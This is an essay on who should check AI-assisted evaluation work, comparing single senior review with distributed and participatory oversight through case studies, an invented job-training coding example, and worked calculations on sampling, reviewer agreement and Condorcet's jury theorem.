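# Participatory and distributed oversight of AI-assisted evaluation

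## How AI is used in evaluation and who checks its work

Evaluation is the systematic judgment of how good or useful something is against stated criteria. A government may want to know whether a job-training programme helped the people who enrolled, or a hospital may want to know whether a chatbot gives patients safe advice. In both cases, evaluators now give part of the work to AI systems, which transcribe and translate interviews, sort answers into categories, score outputs and draft text. This practice is called AI-assisted evaluation. A senior member of the team usually checks what the AI produced, but others argue that the whole team should share this task with the people whom the evaluation describes.

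Programme evaluation is the assessment of a public, charitable or development programme or policy, usually by a professional team. The evaluation of AI systems is the assessment of a model or an application built on one. The two fields share little vocabulary, but the work in both falls into the same seven stages.

| Stage | Programme evaluation | Evaluation of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the training help people into work? | Does the assistant give safe medical advice? |
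| Criteria | Jobs found, wages, participants' satisfaction | A rubric: a written list of what a good answer contains |
| Data | Interviews, surveys, project documents | Test questions and the assistant's answers |
| Coding | Labels on passages of text, such as "satisfied" | Labels for kinds of error |
| Scoring | A rating for each project or result | A mark for each answer, or a choice between two |
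| Interpretation | Why the results came out as they did, and for whom | Where the assistant fails, and how much that matters |
| Report | Findings and advice for the commissioner | A published result, or a decision about release |

"Coding" here means attaching labels to pieces of text so that an evaluator can count and compare them.

### AI in programme evaluation

Organisations can use AI before anyone has gathered data for an evaluation, including to help choose what to look for. *AI in Evaluation*, a UNICEF presentation (Safarnejad, Alonso Valckx and colleagues, 2026), includes a tool on trial at UNICEF India that reviews terms of reference, the documents in which a commissioner sets an evaluation's questions. The tool comments on how these documents and final reports treat gender, disability, caste and religion. Staff make any changes themselves, because UNICEF wants them to learn from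 the exercise. At the next stage, Perry, Moses and Pinter (2026) describe in *The evaluator's guide to generative AI* how their consultancy, Itad, used Microsoft's Copilot to help develop the analytical framework for an evaluation of climate research grants.

The UNICEF team tried an AI interviewer in an evaluation of a school technology programme in the Maldives. Evaluators visited 11 of the programme's 15 schools in person. In the other four, a conversational agent interviewed principals, teachers and parents, and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. The agent was cheap and consistent, but fewer people took part or finished than in human interviews, and many answered only yes or no. It also had little ability to challenge inconsistent statements and could not observe non-verbal cues.

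Transcription and translation have gone better. In *From Pilot to Practice*, Nelson, Glucroft and Pucilowski (2026) tested commercial tools for evaluations at the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency. They scored the best translation tool 9.5 out of 10, and AI saved more than $30,000 on a single evaluation in Niger. They also found that accents and poor audio affected the output, and that the tools tended to "help" conversations make sense. This is worrying because a fluent transcript doesn't show where the software guessed. Alberti and Lineham, in *AI for development evaluation*, note that AI platforms for summarising evidence also have limited capacity in non-Western languages and rarely capture oral evidence.

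Practitioners are more cautious about using AI for coding. Nelson's team found that results varied with the model, the prompt, the list of codes and the background information, and found no single right configuration. Itad's staff had hoped that a tool called CoLoop would replace manual coding of more than 50 interviews about an anti-corruption programme in Nigeria, but the themes it generated were too crude to answer the evaluation questions. After several failed attempts, the staff coded every transcript by hand and then gave the tool the excerpts for one code at a time, which worked.

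Itad's climate evaluation showed a similar split in scoring and interpretation. Copilot extracted facts from hundreds of grant proposals reliably, but it misclassified proposals when a criterion depended on context, and its counts were inconsistent, so the analysts did the counting in spreadsheets. Its summaries also blurred the differences between award winners and applicants who were only longlisted. Perry and colleagues conclude that AI is good at extracting information and people are good at interpreting it. They are reporting on their own firm's projects, and Itad is building AI platforms for clients, so it has some interest in a favourable verdict. I find their account more credible because they describe the failures in detail.

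Other evaluators are less careful. In ALNAP's *AI Is Revolutionizing Everything. Why Do Evaluations Still Look the Same?* (2026), an external evaluator for UN agencies observes that most peers already use AI for document review, coding and drafting, "sometimes for more than they say". Powell (2026), who works on analysing interviews and reports, warns that some evaluators ask AI to do the whole analysis in one request, such as to summarise a set of interviews.

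APPAM's *2026 AI Survey* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common AI use is. The survey, run by a professional association for public policy research, received 322 responses in April and May. In the past year, 84% of respondents had used a general-purpose AI assistant for research or policy analysis, and about two-thirds used AI tools at least weekly. The association sent an open invitation, so people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, and policy researchers are a broader group than programme evaluators. Still, AI use has spread faster than the rules for it. In the survey, 38% said their institution had no formal rules, although professional guidance has begun to appear, such as the ethical principles from the United Nations Evaluation Group (UNEG, 2025).

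### LLM judges

Evaluators of AI systems often use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares outputs, often those of another model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one answer, for example from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers. In reference-guided scoring, it rates an answer against a reference answer, which helps with factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

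AI can also write test questions. An application still in development has no real users, so MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You're Skimping On* suggests that developers have a language model write the questions. People then check them and review the application's answers by hand. Experts may write the grading rubrics, as they did for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. An AI judge can then apply the rubrics to far more answers than the experts could read.

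*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites early work in which strong LLM judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, and later work showing that agreement varies with the task and the human raters' expertise. Judges tend to favour text they generated themselves, and in pairwise comparisons the order of the answers can sway their verdict. Scoring one answer at a time does not entirely remove this position bias, because choosing a score from a rubric is in effect a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found position bias in that choice across six judges and four datasets. The rubric's wording may also affect the score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates whether it contains clues to the score that are unrelated to the answer under review.

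An AI judge's consistency is weak evidence that its scores are accurate. *Screening LLM Judges* describes a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. The usual check is therefore to compare the judge with people. Snorkel AI, a company that sells tools for this work, describes a procedure in which subject experts give verdicts on 100 conversations and an engineer adjusts the judge until its verdicts match theirs closely enough. In the company's example, agreement ranged from 85% to 98% depending on the criterion and the topic, so a single average would hide this variation.

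### Four powers of oversight

Oversight is the ability to see how an evaluation is being made, question it, and have it corrected or stopped. A person can have one of these four powers without the others.

Seeing the AI's work requires access to the source material, the instructions given to the AI and its output. Nelson and colleagues stress the need for an audit trail, which ordinary chatbots do not provide. Questioning the work means asking for reasons and being entitled to an answer. The Itad team did a version of this when it compared about 15% of the early grant proposals with what Copilot had extracted from them. Correcting the work means changing the result, as Itad staff did when they reviewed and fixed every CoLoop transcript. Stopping means halting a use of AI or the evaluation itself. Nelson's team did this on a small scale when it found that ChatGPT was inconsistent at removing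 identifying details from interviews and went back to removing them manually.

In all of these cases the power lay with the evaluators. Within a team, it usually follows rank. In this hierarchical review, a junior member runs the tool, tidies the output and passes it to a senior member, who approves it. *Quality first*, an account of AI strategy at the Independent Evaluation Group, the World Bank's evaluation office, divides the staff into "doers" (analysts, data scientists and evaluators) and "checkers" (team leaders, managers and the leadership). The doers know much more than the checkers about what the AI did. "The hierarchy can't be omniscient," the office's leaders write, and they have given a group of analysts, data scientists and evaluators a formal role in governing AI alongside a review board. They also accept that some uses should not go ahead, such as AI analysis of interviews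 with vulnerable people.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a team evaluates a job-training programme and interviews 400 participants. A model codes each interview as "satisfied" or "not satisfied". Forty of the interviews are with speakers of a minority dialect, in which a polite refusal can look like approval in writing. The model wrongly codes 12 such refusals as "satisfied" and codes the other 388 interviews correctly.

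| Participants | Interviews | Wrong codes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect speakers | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 360 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 400 | 12 | 3% |

Four groups are involved in the work behind this table. The interviewers met the participants and heard how they spoke. The analyst ran the model and can open any transcript or break the results down by language. The lead evaluator reads the analyst's summary and approves the report. The participants know what they meant, but nobody has shown them the codes. The reader knows the true error rates, but the team knows only what it finds by checking. A lead evaluator who learned that the model was 97% accurate might reasonably approve the report.

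Steve Jacob, a political scientist at Université Laval, describes four pitfalls of AI in programme evaluation that help to explain how such a report could go wrong. The first is the illusion of infallibility. In *Beyond the Hype*, Jacob (2026) points out that these systems normally make errors, and that an overall figure can hide large differences between groups. He gives the example of a model that predicts which pupils will drop out of school. At 85% accuracy, it is wrong 15% of the time, and perhaps far more often for some kinds of pupil. Generative AI may instead present made-up information as fact, such as a reference to a report that does not exist.

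The second pitfall he describes is the black box. An evaluator may be unable to tell whether attendance, grades or family background produced a pupil's risk score. A chatbot may give two evaluators different summaries of the same report, even if they use the same prompt, and leave no record that explains the difference. When colleagues use AI without declaring it, the results are even harder to trace. Jacob puts much weight on reproducibility, but that would not be enough in the job-training case, because a model that made the same 12 mistakes on every run would still be reproducible.

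The third, distortion of reality, concerns what the AI leaves out. Jacob imagines an algorithm that judges an employment programme only by how many people have work after six months, and so misses any gain in well-being or autonomy. The two codes in the invented example, which a person chose and the model applied 400 times, have a similar effect because they can't record that a participant liked the teacher but thought the course useless.

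The fourth and last pitfall is the fairness blindspot, the harm to particular groups when biased results guide decisions. Jacob cites research in which algorithms that estimated park visits from social media images systematically undercounted children and non-white visitors. If the funder of the training programme reads that dialect speakers are content, it has no reason to change the course for them. The 12 errors therefore fall under both the first and fourth pitfalls, which fits Jacob's view that the pitfalls are connected. His article diagnoses these problems through examples, some of them hypothetical, and does not estimate how often each occurs.

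Jacob calls for human validation, mainly by the professional evaluator, with support from employers and commissioners. Two proposals would involve more people. Distributed oversight would give people at every level of the team, including the interviewers and the analyst, defined powers to check, question and correct the AI's work. Participatory oversight would give some of those powers to the affected community, the people whose lives the evaluation describes or may change. Their role could range from consultation to a veto.

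## Checking by a senior evaluator: the case for it and its limits

Before a team shares out the checking, it should ask what would be wrong with leaving it to the lead evaluator. The case for hierarchical review rests on four premises:

1. Experienced evaluators detect errors that tools and junior colleagues miss.
2. One person has to answer for the result.
3. A single standard keeps scores consistent.
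4. One reviewer costs less than several.

All four are partly true, but they don't all point to the same person.

### Four reasons to leave it to the lead

A lead evaluator who has read hundreds of reports may well notice a reference that does not exist, or a finding too neat for the data. In *Considerations and Practical Applications for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Evaluations*, a technical note for the agricultural research partnership CGIAR, Cekova, Corsetti and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to use AI preferably where they have enough specialist insight to judge what it contributes. That is a good reason to have someone knowledgeable do the check, but different errors call for different knowledge. To see that a participant in the invented job-training example was politely refusing, a reader has to know how speakers of that dialect refuse. An interviewer may know this after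 a week of fieldwork, even if a lead evaluator with thirty years in the profession does not.

One person also needs to be responsible for the work. Helming and Marsh (2026) warn that when several people review a piece of work, each may assume that another will catch the problems. Their guidelines for officials and politicians, *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, recommend naming a single owner who can explain and defend how a chatbot influenced the work. But this owner is someone who does the task, and a different person checks it. The checker may be more senior or a specialist in AI accountability. One person can therefore answer for a result without being the only checker or the boss.

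Consistency is easier to grant. Two reviewers with different ideas of "satisfied" produce scores that nobody can compare, and a single reviewer avoids this. She also repeats her own mistakes consistently. Suppose that 24 of the 40 dialect speakers were satisfied and 16 were not. The model turned 12 refusals into approvals, so it coded 36 as "satisfied". If the lead accepts every code and an interviewer who knows the dialect recodes the interviews correctly, the two agree on 28 of 40, or 70%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

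$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.29$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which is $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. A team that gets 0.29 should go back to the transcripts. A team with one reviewer has no second set of codes to compare, so it gets no such warning.

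Checking by a single reviewer takes little time mainly when she reads only a sample of the transcripts. At 15 minutes each, reading all 400 would take her 100 hours, while reading 20 would take five. Showing her the AI's codes may not speed up the reading. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a text-labelling experiment in which people who reviewed AI suggestions were no faster than people who labelled from scratch. If she reads only a sample, the value of her check depends on what that sample can reveal.

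### One trusted expert

The best current case for a senior evaluator comes from the evaluation of AI systems. Hamel Husain, an engineer who advises companies on testing AI products, argues in *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) that most small and medium-sized companies should appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" who decides what counts as a good output. The expert can take advice but leads the process. Husain would choose a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents, and a customer service director for automated support.

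Husain thinks a single judge ends disputes over labels and keeps the team from stalling. If a team feels it needs five experts to judge one interaction, he suspects it has defined its product too broadly. His version is stronger than ordinary hierarchical review because he selects the judge for knowledge of the subject rather than for rank.

He offers this as practical advice, without a study behind it. It suits a product team, which can revise its standard next month and whose customers can complain or leave if they dislike the chatbot. But a programme evaluation often ends in one report, and the participants may have no other programme to go to. Narrowing the scope isn't an option either, because a public job-training programme can't drop its dialect speakers to make itself easier to evaluate.

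Husain makes an exception for larger organisations and those that work across several domains or cultural contexts, which may need several annotators and should measure how much they agree. He adds that one expert is often enough even in a large company. The job-training evaluation seems to fall under this exception. His advice to use one expert works best where the product is narrow and it is clear who the expert is.

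### Whom the guidance puts in charge

Guidance for programme evaluators tends to keep responsibility with professionals, but it divides the checking in different ways. Cekova and colleagues are the most specific. They leave accountability for quality with the evaluator and the evaluation manager, who supervise the AI through five "loops", each with its own question:

- Did the AI do what we asked?
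- Is its output correct?
- Is the method appropriate here?
- Whose values and views determine what is right?
- What kind of knowledge does the evaluation now rest on?

A lead evaluator can check from her desk whether the AI followed its instructions. She is less able to judge whose values its output reflects, because her own may be among them.

The CGIAR note also gives affected people some say. Evaluators should tell participants about the use of AI, and the note suggests drafting a process for opting out. Evaluators should seek agreement on AI use from stakeholders as well as the commissioner, because people's comfort with the technology affects whether they see the findings as legitimate. If stakeholders object midway, evaluators should be ready to change the plan. A farmer might use these provisions to keep her interview out of a model, but they would not in themselves let her correct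 the code a model had assigned to it. "Stakeholders" can also mean a ministry as well as a farmer.

Nafizah, Salihu and Jibril (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation*, start with the funder, one level above the evaluator. Their review for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's public research funder, found little evidence on the use of AI in evaluation. They advise UKRI to set out who is accountable when AI-supported work causes errors or harm, to ensure strong human oversight, and to keep talking with evaluators about their use of AI. They also provide checklists for evaluators. The review considers affected people when it lists equity among the structural risks of AI, but its eight recommendations concern what UKRI and its evaluators should do.

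The Data and AI Working Group of UNEG wrote a more general reference document, which UNEG approved at its 2025 annual meeting. It sets out five ethical principles for AI in UN evaluations and explains why evaluators need a more comprehensive protocol. A team can use the principles to work out what a good check should respect, but somebody still has to decide who reads which transcript.

The AI in Evaluation Decision-Making framework (AIDEM) replaces sign-off by one person with a group decision. *Aiding Evaluator Ethical Decision Making About How and When to Use AI in Evaluation* (Mason, Melvin and colleagues, 2026) sets out its six steps to help evaluators decide when and how to use AI tools. According to slides for gLOCAL Evaluation Week (2026), a programme of evaluation events, those involved define consensus, use it to reach the final decision and record all viewpoints. They then schedule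 a review of what worked and what they had not expected. A junior analyst whose objection is on record has some protection if the tool later fails. Affected people benefit from consensus only if the team includes them in it. AIDEM also deals mainly with choosing a tool, so someone still has to catch the tool's mistakes afterwards.

### What a sample of 20 can reveal

Cekova and colleagues suggest sampling as one way to catch those mistakes. Suppose the lead in the job-training example draws 20 of the 400 interviews at random and compares each with its code. Twelve of the 400 codes are wrong. The chance that her sample contains none of them is

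$$\frac{\binom{388}{20}}{\binom{400}{20}} \approx 0.54$$

The top of the fraction is the number of ways to choose 20 interviews from the 388 with correct codes, and the bottom is the number of ways to choose any 20. She is slightly more likely than not to find no errors. In another 35% of samples she finds exactly one, which looks like a random slip and is compatible with the model's overall accuracy of 97%. She finds two or more only in the remaining samples.

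Other ways of choosing the interviews give very different results:

| Interviews the lead reads | Errors she can expect to see | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 0.6 | 54% |
| 2 dialect, 18 other | 0.6 | 48% |
| 10 dialect, 10 other | 3 | 1.5% |
| 20 dialect | 6 | about 1 in 44,000 |
| 88 at random | 2.6 | just under 5% |

Giving each group its proportional share of the sample barely helps, because dialect speakers make up only a tenth of the participants. Reading more interviews helps, but the lead needs to read 88 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Twenty interviews with dialect speakers would almost certainly expose the problem, but she would draw that sample only if she already suspected that the errors were in that group.

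A team could rely less on suspicion by routinely oversampling small groups. But the number of groups grows quickly when the team considers language, age, sex, region and disability, and five interviews from each of 20 groups make 100. Somebody has to decide which groups to examine, and the interviewers who heard the refusals are better placed to do so than a lead who has read a summary.

The figures also hold only if the lead recognises every error she reads. If she recognises only half of them, the chance that she finds none in a random sample of 20 rises from 54% to 74%. If she can't tell a polite refusal from approval, she will find none even by reading all 40 dialect interviews.

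### Reviewers who have seen the AI's answer

A lead may miss errors she would otherwise recognise because she can already see the AI's code. Schroeder and colleagues measured how strongly such suggestions influence people. They recruited 410 crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, to label excerpts from community conversations. The main dataset had 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Community workers had created the list of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism".

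Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided, and three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Of these three, one saw the suggestions as a line of text, another saw the same text with a note that they came from AI, and the third saw them as answers already highlighted on the form. Each person was in only one group.

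| Measure | Unaided | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with GPT-4 when three of five people had to agree | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap with GPT-4 when all five had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with people's labels as the standard | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

With Llama, a model from Meta, the F1 score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that the model finds. The researchers calculated the 0.79 from the group that saw plain text suggestions. They also asked the aided groups to rate the suggestions, which may account for the extra time.

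Inattention doesn't explain the result, because the aided groups did not fail simple comprehension checks significantly more often than the unaided group. They also reported more confidence in their answers. People adopted the suggestions even though they were told the suggestions came from AI.

Suggestions on this scale can change an evaluation's findings. Without help, the crowdworkers applied "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, which made it the rarest of the three personal motives for vaccination. With text suggestions, they applied it to 19, which tied it with the wish to get back to normal. An evaluator who used the aided labels could give a health department quite different advice about what persuades people.

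When teams check an LLM judge against human verdicts, its measured accuracy can rise sharply if the people see the judge's verdicts first, even though the judge has not improved. Adding a second reviewer may not help if both have seen the same suggestion, since that alone will tend to make them agree. Helming and Marsh advise teams to treat similar chatbot-assisted answers as a sign of shared influence, not as consensus.

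The people in the experiment lost much of their independence as a check on the model, but the experiment does not show that the aided labels were worse. The task was subjective, and GPT-4 may have pointed out labels that people had overlooked. A senior evaluator may also be harder to sway than a crowdworker. Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists, or people with ties to the community, might respond differently, and leave the question to later research. But a lead in a hierarchical review often sees a junior colleague's approval as well as the AI's answer, which gives her one more reason to agree.

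The problem is subtler with drafted text. Helming and Marsh imagine an official who asks a chatbot for the best way to reduce traffic congestion. The chatbot might recommend congestion charges because they are efficient, or public transport because it serves all income levels. Both answers are factually defensible, so an official who checks only the facts would approve either, and the chatbot would in effect have chosen between efficiency and equity.

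Researchers who work on human-AI complementarity hope that people and AI systems together might be more accurate than either alone, since they tend to make mistakes on different cases. One approach is to give human raters AI assistance, such as a tool that finds the relevant passage. Another is to send each case to the rater, human or AI, who is more likely to get it right. In the job-training example, the model could code 360 interviews and interviewers who know the dialect could code the other 40.

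Both approaches require the person to contribute something that the model lacks, and a person who simply adopts the model's label contributes nothing. The lead could protect her independence by coding her sample before she opens the AI's codes. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing the model's confidence or alternative labels might also reduce the influence of its suggestions.

### Oversight that people cannot perform

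Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion from evidence of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. These policies accept an algorithm's risks on the condition that a person can correct it. Green argues that people cannot do so reliably, because they often defer to bad advice or override good advice. He concludes that the policies make flawed algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors escape blame for the resulting harm.

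He proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use, produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review.

The main question is whether people are unable to oversee algorithms or only fail to do so under the usual conditions. An official who handles many cases may have minutes for each, while a lead evaluator may have days and can return to the transcripts. But a lead who signs off the coding of 400 interviews after reading 20 of them takes responsibility for 380 she has not read, so Green's point about blame applies directly to her.

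Later writers accept much of his diagnosis and ask what would make oversight work. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes principles of institutional design that assume overseers will sometimes fail. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, sets out what an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The lead in the job-training example can change the report, and nothing suggests she has bad intentions, but she lacks access to the fact that matters, which is what the dialect speakers meant.

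Helming and Marsh propose a more practical approach, in which the person using the chatbot keeps a short record of what it contributed, what they accepted or doubted, and which other framings of the issue they considered. The checker reads the record and sends the work back if the record shows no real challenge to the chatbot. This makes rubber-stamping easier to spot, although even a conscientious record can leave out a problem that nobody on the team noticed.

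Evaluation teams could also gather the evidence Green demands by running a small test. A commissioner might plant ten wrong codes in the sample a lead checks and count how many she finds. If she finds five, the 74% chance of a false all-clear is a better estimate than the 54%.

### AI use that staff do not declare

None of these checks works as intended if the lead doesn't know where her colleagues used AI. Jacob discusses "shadow AI", in which staff revise text, summarise documents or draft reports with AI without telling colleagues or clients. He thinks they often do this more out of embarrassment than bad faith, because they fear that using AI looks too easy or unprofessional. The secrecy can also do harm outside the evaluation, for example when someone exposes sensitive information by entering confidential interviews into a tool.

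Suppose the analyst in the job-training example says that she coded the transcripts by hand. The lead will count the analyst's reading as one check and her own as another. But the analyst may have accepted a model's labels as readily as the crowdworkers did. The lead would then be the first person to look at the labels critically, without knowing it.

Nobody has good figures on how often evaluators use AI without disclosing it. Nafizah and colleagues found little discussion of disclosure in the literature, partly because most of the studies they reviewed openly tested AI. They propose interviews to learn why evaluators might avoid disclosure. They also advise UKRI to adopt norms that reward openness, for instance by stressing that disclosure increases trust.

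Contracts can help by requiring disclosure. Under a sample clause in the CGIAR note, consultants must disclose any AI use involving personal or sensitive data and obtain approval in advance. Cekova and colleagues also recommend that teams document AI use throughout an evaluation and distinguish light editing from drafting substantial text, though they say that people tend to neglect this documentation.

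However, a clause does little to reveal a breach. Hierarchical review also gives junior staff a reason not to disclose their use of AI, since the person they would tell also judges their work. A lead who wants honest answers could start by declaring her own use of AI on the same form.

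## Spreading the checking across a team

Distributed oversight gives people at every level of a team defined powers. Before the work starts, the team agrees who can check, question and correct what, and what happens when two people disagree. A good test is whether a junior member can have a result corrected. Suppose that an interviewer in the job-training example opens a transcript that the model coded "satisfied" and says that the participant was politely refusing. If the lead evaluator can ignore her, the team still has hierarchical review, only with more people involved. Under distributed oversight, her objection reopens the code whatever her rank, and the code can stand only if somebody gives a reason that she can see and answer.

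Delegation fails this test because a lead who hands the coding to an analyst can overrule her without explanation. Division of labour also fails it, because the interviewers interview, the analyst codes and the lead writes, and none of them has the right to question the others' work. Crowdsourcing gathers many judgments but gives nobody the power to contest the outcome. In the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, a worker whose label lost the vote had no chance to argue for it.

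### Ways to share the checking

Every reviewer, not only the lead, can judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person and a model judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a majority vote decides. In the job-training example, an interviewer who coded the 40 dialect interviews correctly would agree with the model on 28 and leave 12 for a third reader. The result would then depend on who that reader is. A lead who can't recognise a polite refusal would side with the model all 12 times, outvoting the interviewer. A second interviewer would be a better choice. The procedure also misses any mistake that the person and the model both make, because it accepts every answer they agree on.

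A log of disagreements records the passage, the AI's code, the reviewer's code and reason, and who settled the matter and how. It can reveal patterns, such as 12 disputes over the same dialect, that suggest a common cause rather than isolated slips. The log also gives the team evidence besides the AI's own explanations. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The paper suggests that patterns of disagreement may be more useful to a human arbiter than explanations.

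Zhou, Meijer-Irons and Murillo (2026), in *Structuring Human-AI Productive Interdependence by Strategic Level of Automation Selection*, report a better experience with explanations from their analysis of employee surveys at Google. For each code, the model had to give a clue from the text and its reasoning, which they say made subtle flaws easy to catch. But the team had written the list of codes and already checked 900 of the model's labels by hand, so they were unusually well prepared to disagree with it.

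A right to pause lets any team member halt a use of AI until someone has looked into a problem. Similarly, a Toyota assembly worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they cannot fix the problem in time. In an evaluation, an interviewer who found three refusals that the model had misread in one morning could stop it from coding more dialect interviews until two people had read a batch of them. The team would need to agree in advance how long a pause lasts and who can lift it, preferably someone other than the person who chose the tool. A needless pause may delay the work by a day or two, but a published report is hard to take back.

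Senior staff usually check their junior colleagues' work, but they use AI too. A lead may ask a chatbot to summarise the findings the evening before the report is due, when no junior colleague will see the text again. The analyst who made the tables is most likely to notice that "most participants" has become "participants". A team could require whoever produced a figure to read every sentence that relies on it, and the lead to mark the passages a chatbot drafted. If the check is routine, junior staff can do it without seeming to accuse anyone.

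Teams can also examine findings together. *AI Is Revolutionizing Everything. Where Can (Human) Evaluators Add the Most Value?* (2026), a commentary from the policy research institute GPPi, recommends structured analysis workshops, both within the evaluation team and between the team and the evaluation office. People with relevant experience would scrutinise early findings and add political context. Sagmeister, who wrote the commentary and works as an external evaluator for UN agencies, worries that AI drifts towards consensus, copies the promotional tone of policy documents and takes stated intentions at face value.

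The commentary doesn't specify which team members should attend the workshop. A workshop distributes oversight only if the interviewers attend and can change a finding. It would help if everyone wrote down their view of each finding before the discussion, since junior members may otherwise adjust their views to match the lead's.

### What three reviewers catch

For errors of fact, where a code is simply right or wrong, arithmetic can show what extra reviewers add. (Disagreements about values need other methods.) Suppose that three people check every code independently. Each notices 60% of the wrong codes and mistakenly objects to 10% of the right ones. If one objection is enough to reopen a code, an error survives only when all three miss it, so the share they catch is

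$$1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936$$

If two of them must object, the share is

$$3(0.6^2)(0.4) + 0.6^3 = 0.648$$

Putting 10% in place of 60% gives the false alarms, which are 27.1% under the one-objection rule and 2.8% under the two-objection rule. The job-training example has 12 wrong codes and 388 right ones, so the team could expect these results:

| Who must object | Share of errors caught | Wrong codes reopened | Right codes reopened |
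|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer, working alone | 60% | 7.2 | 38.8 |
| Any one of three | 93.6% | 11.2 | 105.1 |
| Any two of three | 64.8% | 7.8 | 10.9 |

At 15 minutes an interview, the second look would take about 29 hours if one objection is enough to trigger it and about five hours if two are needed. The team needs this step because changing a code automatically after two objections would correct about eight errors and introduce about 11. When 97% of codes are already right, even a small rate of false alarms produces more mistakes than the reviewers remove.

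It also matters who reviews the objections. Suppose every objection goes to a lead who recognises 60% of errors herself and gets no help from the objector's reasons. The team then corrects 93.6% × 60%, or about 56%, of its errors, slightly fewer than the lead would have caught by reading everything alone. Having more people look for errors therefore gains nothing if the person who decides on corrections can't recognise the errors they find. An objection with a reason attached, such as "in this dialect that phrase is a refusal", could help the lead recognise far more.

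These figures depend on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all three have seen the model's code, and that it misleads them about some of the same errors. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall:

| Errors that all three miss because of the AI's code | Caught if one must object | Caught if two must object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 64.8% |
| 20% | 78.8% | 67.5% |
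| 40% | 60% | 60% |

In the last row, the second and third reviewers add nothing. Testing each reviewer separately wouldn't reveal this, because everyone scores 60% in every row. A commissioner who plants wrong codes should therefore give all the reviewers the same ones and count how many nobody catches.

### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

The two-objection rule is a small case of Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. It assumes that each member is right with the same probability $p$, that $p$ is greater than one half, and that whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the group's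 size and approaches 1. For an odd number of members $n$, it is

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is 0.6, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three members, 75% with 11 and about 98% with 101.

A later version of the theorem fits code checking better because it covers both mistakes a reviewer can make, accepting a wrong code and objecting to a right one. It requires each reviewer to be right more than half the time in both cases. The three reviewers in the calculation meet this requirement, since each catches 60% of wrong codes and accepts 90% of right ones. The two-objection rule raises these figures to 64.8% and 97.2%. If each reviewer caught only 40% of wrong codes, the rule would catch 35.2%, fewer than any one reviewer would catch alone.

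The assumption of equal ability fits the job-training team badly. Suppose the interviewer recognises 90% of the refusals that the model coded as approval, while the lead and the analyst each recognise 10%. Under the two-objection rule, the team catches only 17% of them, because the interviewer needs a colleague to object too, and both colleagues usually miss the problem. When one person knows much more than the others, her objection alone has to be enough to reopen a code.

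Keeping reviewers apart also doesn't guarantee independence, since shared evidence, a shared method or even a noisy room can push them all toward the same mistakes. Three people who read the same transcript may all misunderstand it in the same way because they can't hear the participant's tone of voice, even before any AI is involved. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, describes AI assistance as a new kind of social influence, in which many people privately consult a single authoritative source.

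*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured shared mistakes in the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts from 6,608 people on 497 questions that were later resolved. If the most accurate tenth of forecasters made mistakes independently, all three members of a trio from that group would be wrong on 0.15% of questions. The actual figure was 2.95%, about 20 times as high. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. But trios from the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were all wrong 21% more often than trios from different teams. Forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random, so seeing the forecasts may not explain the whole difference. The result suggests that evaluators can safely train reviewers together, as long as each reviewer records a judgment before seeing anyone else's.

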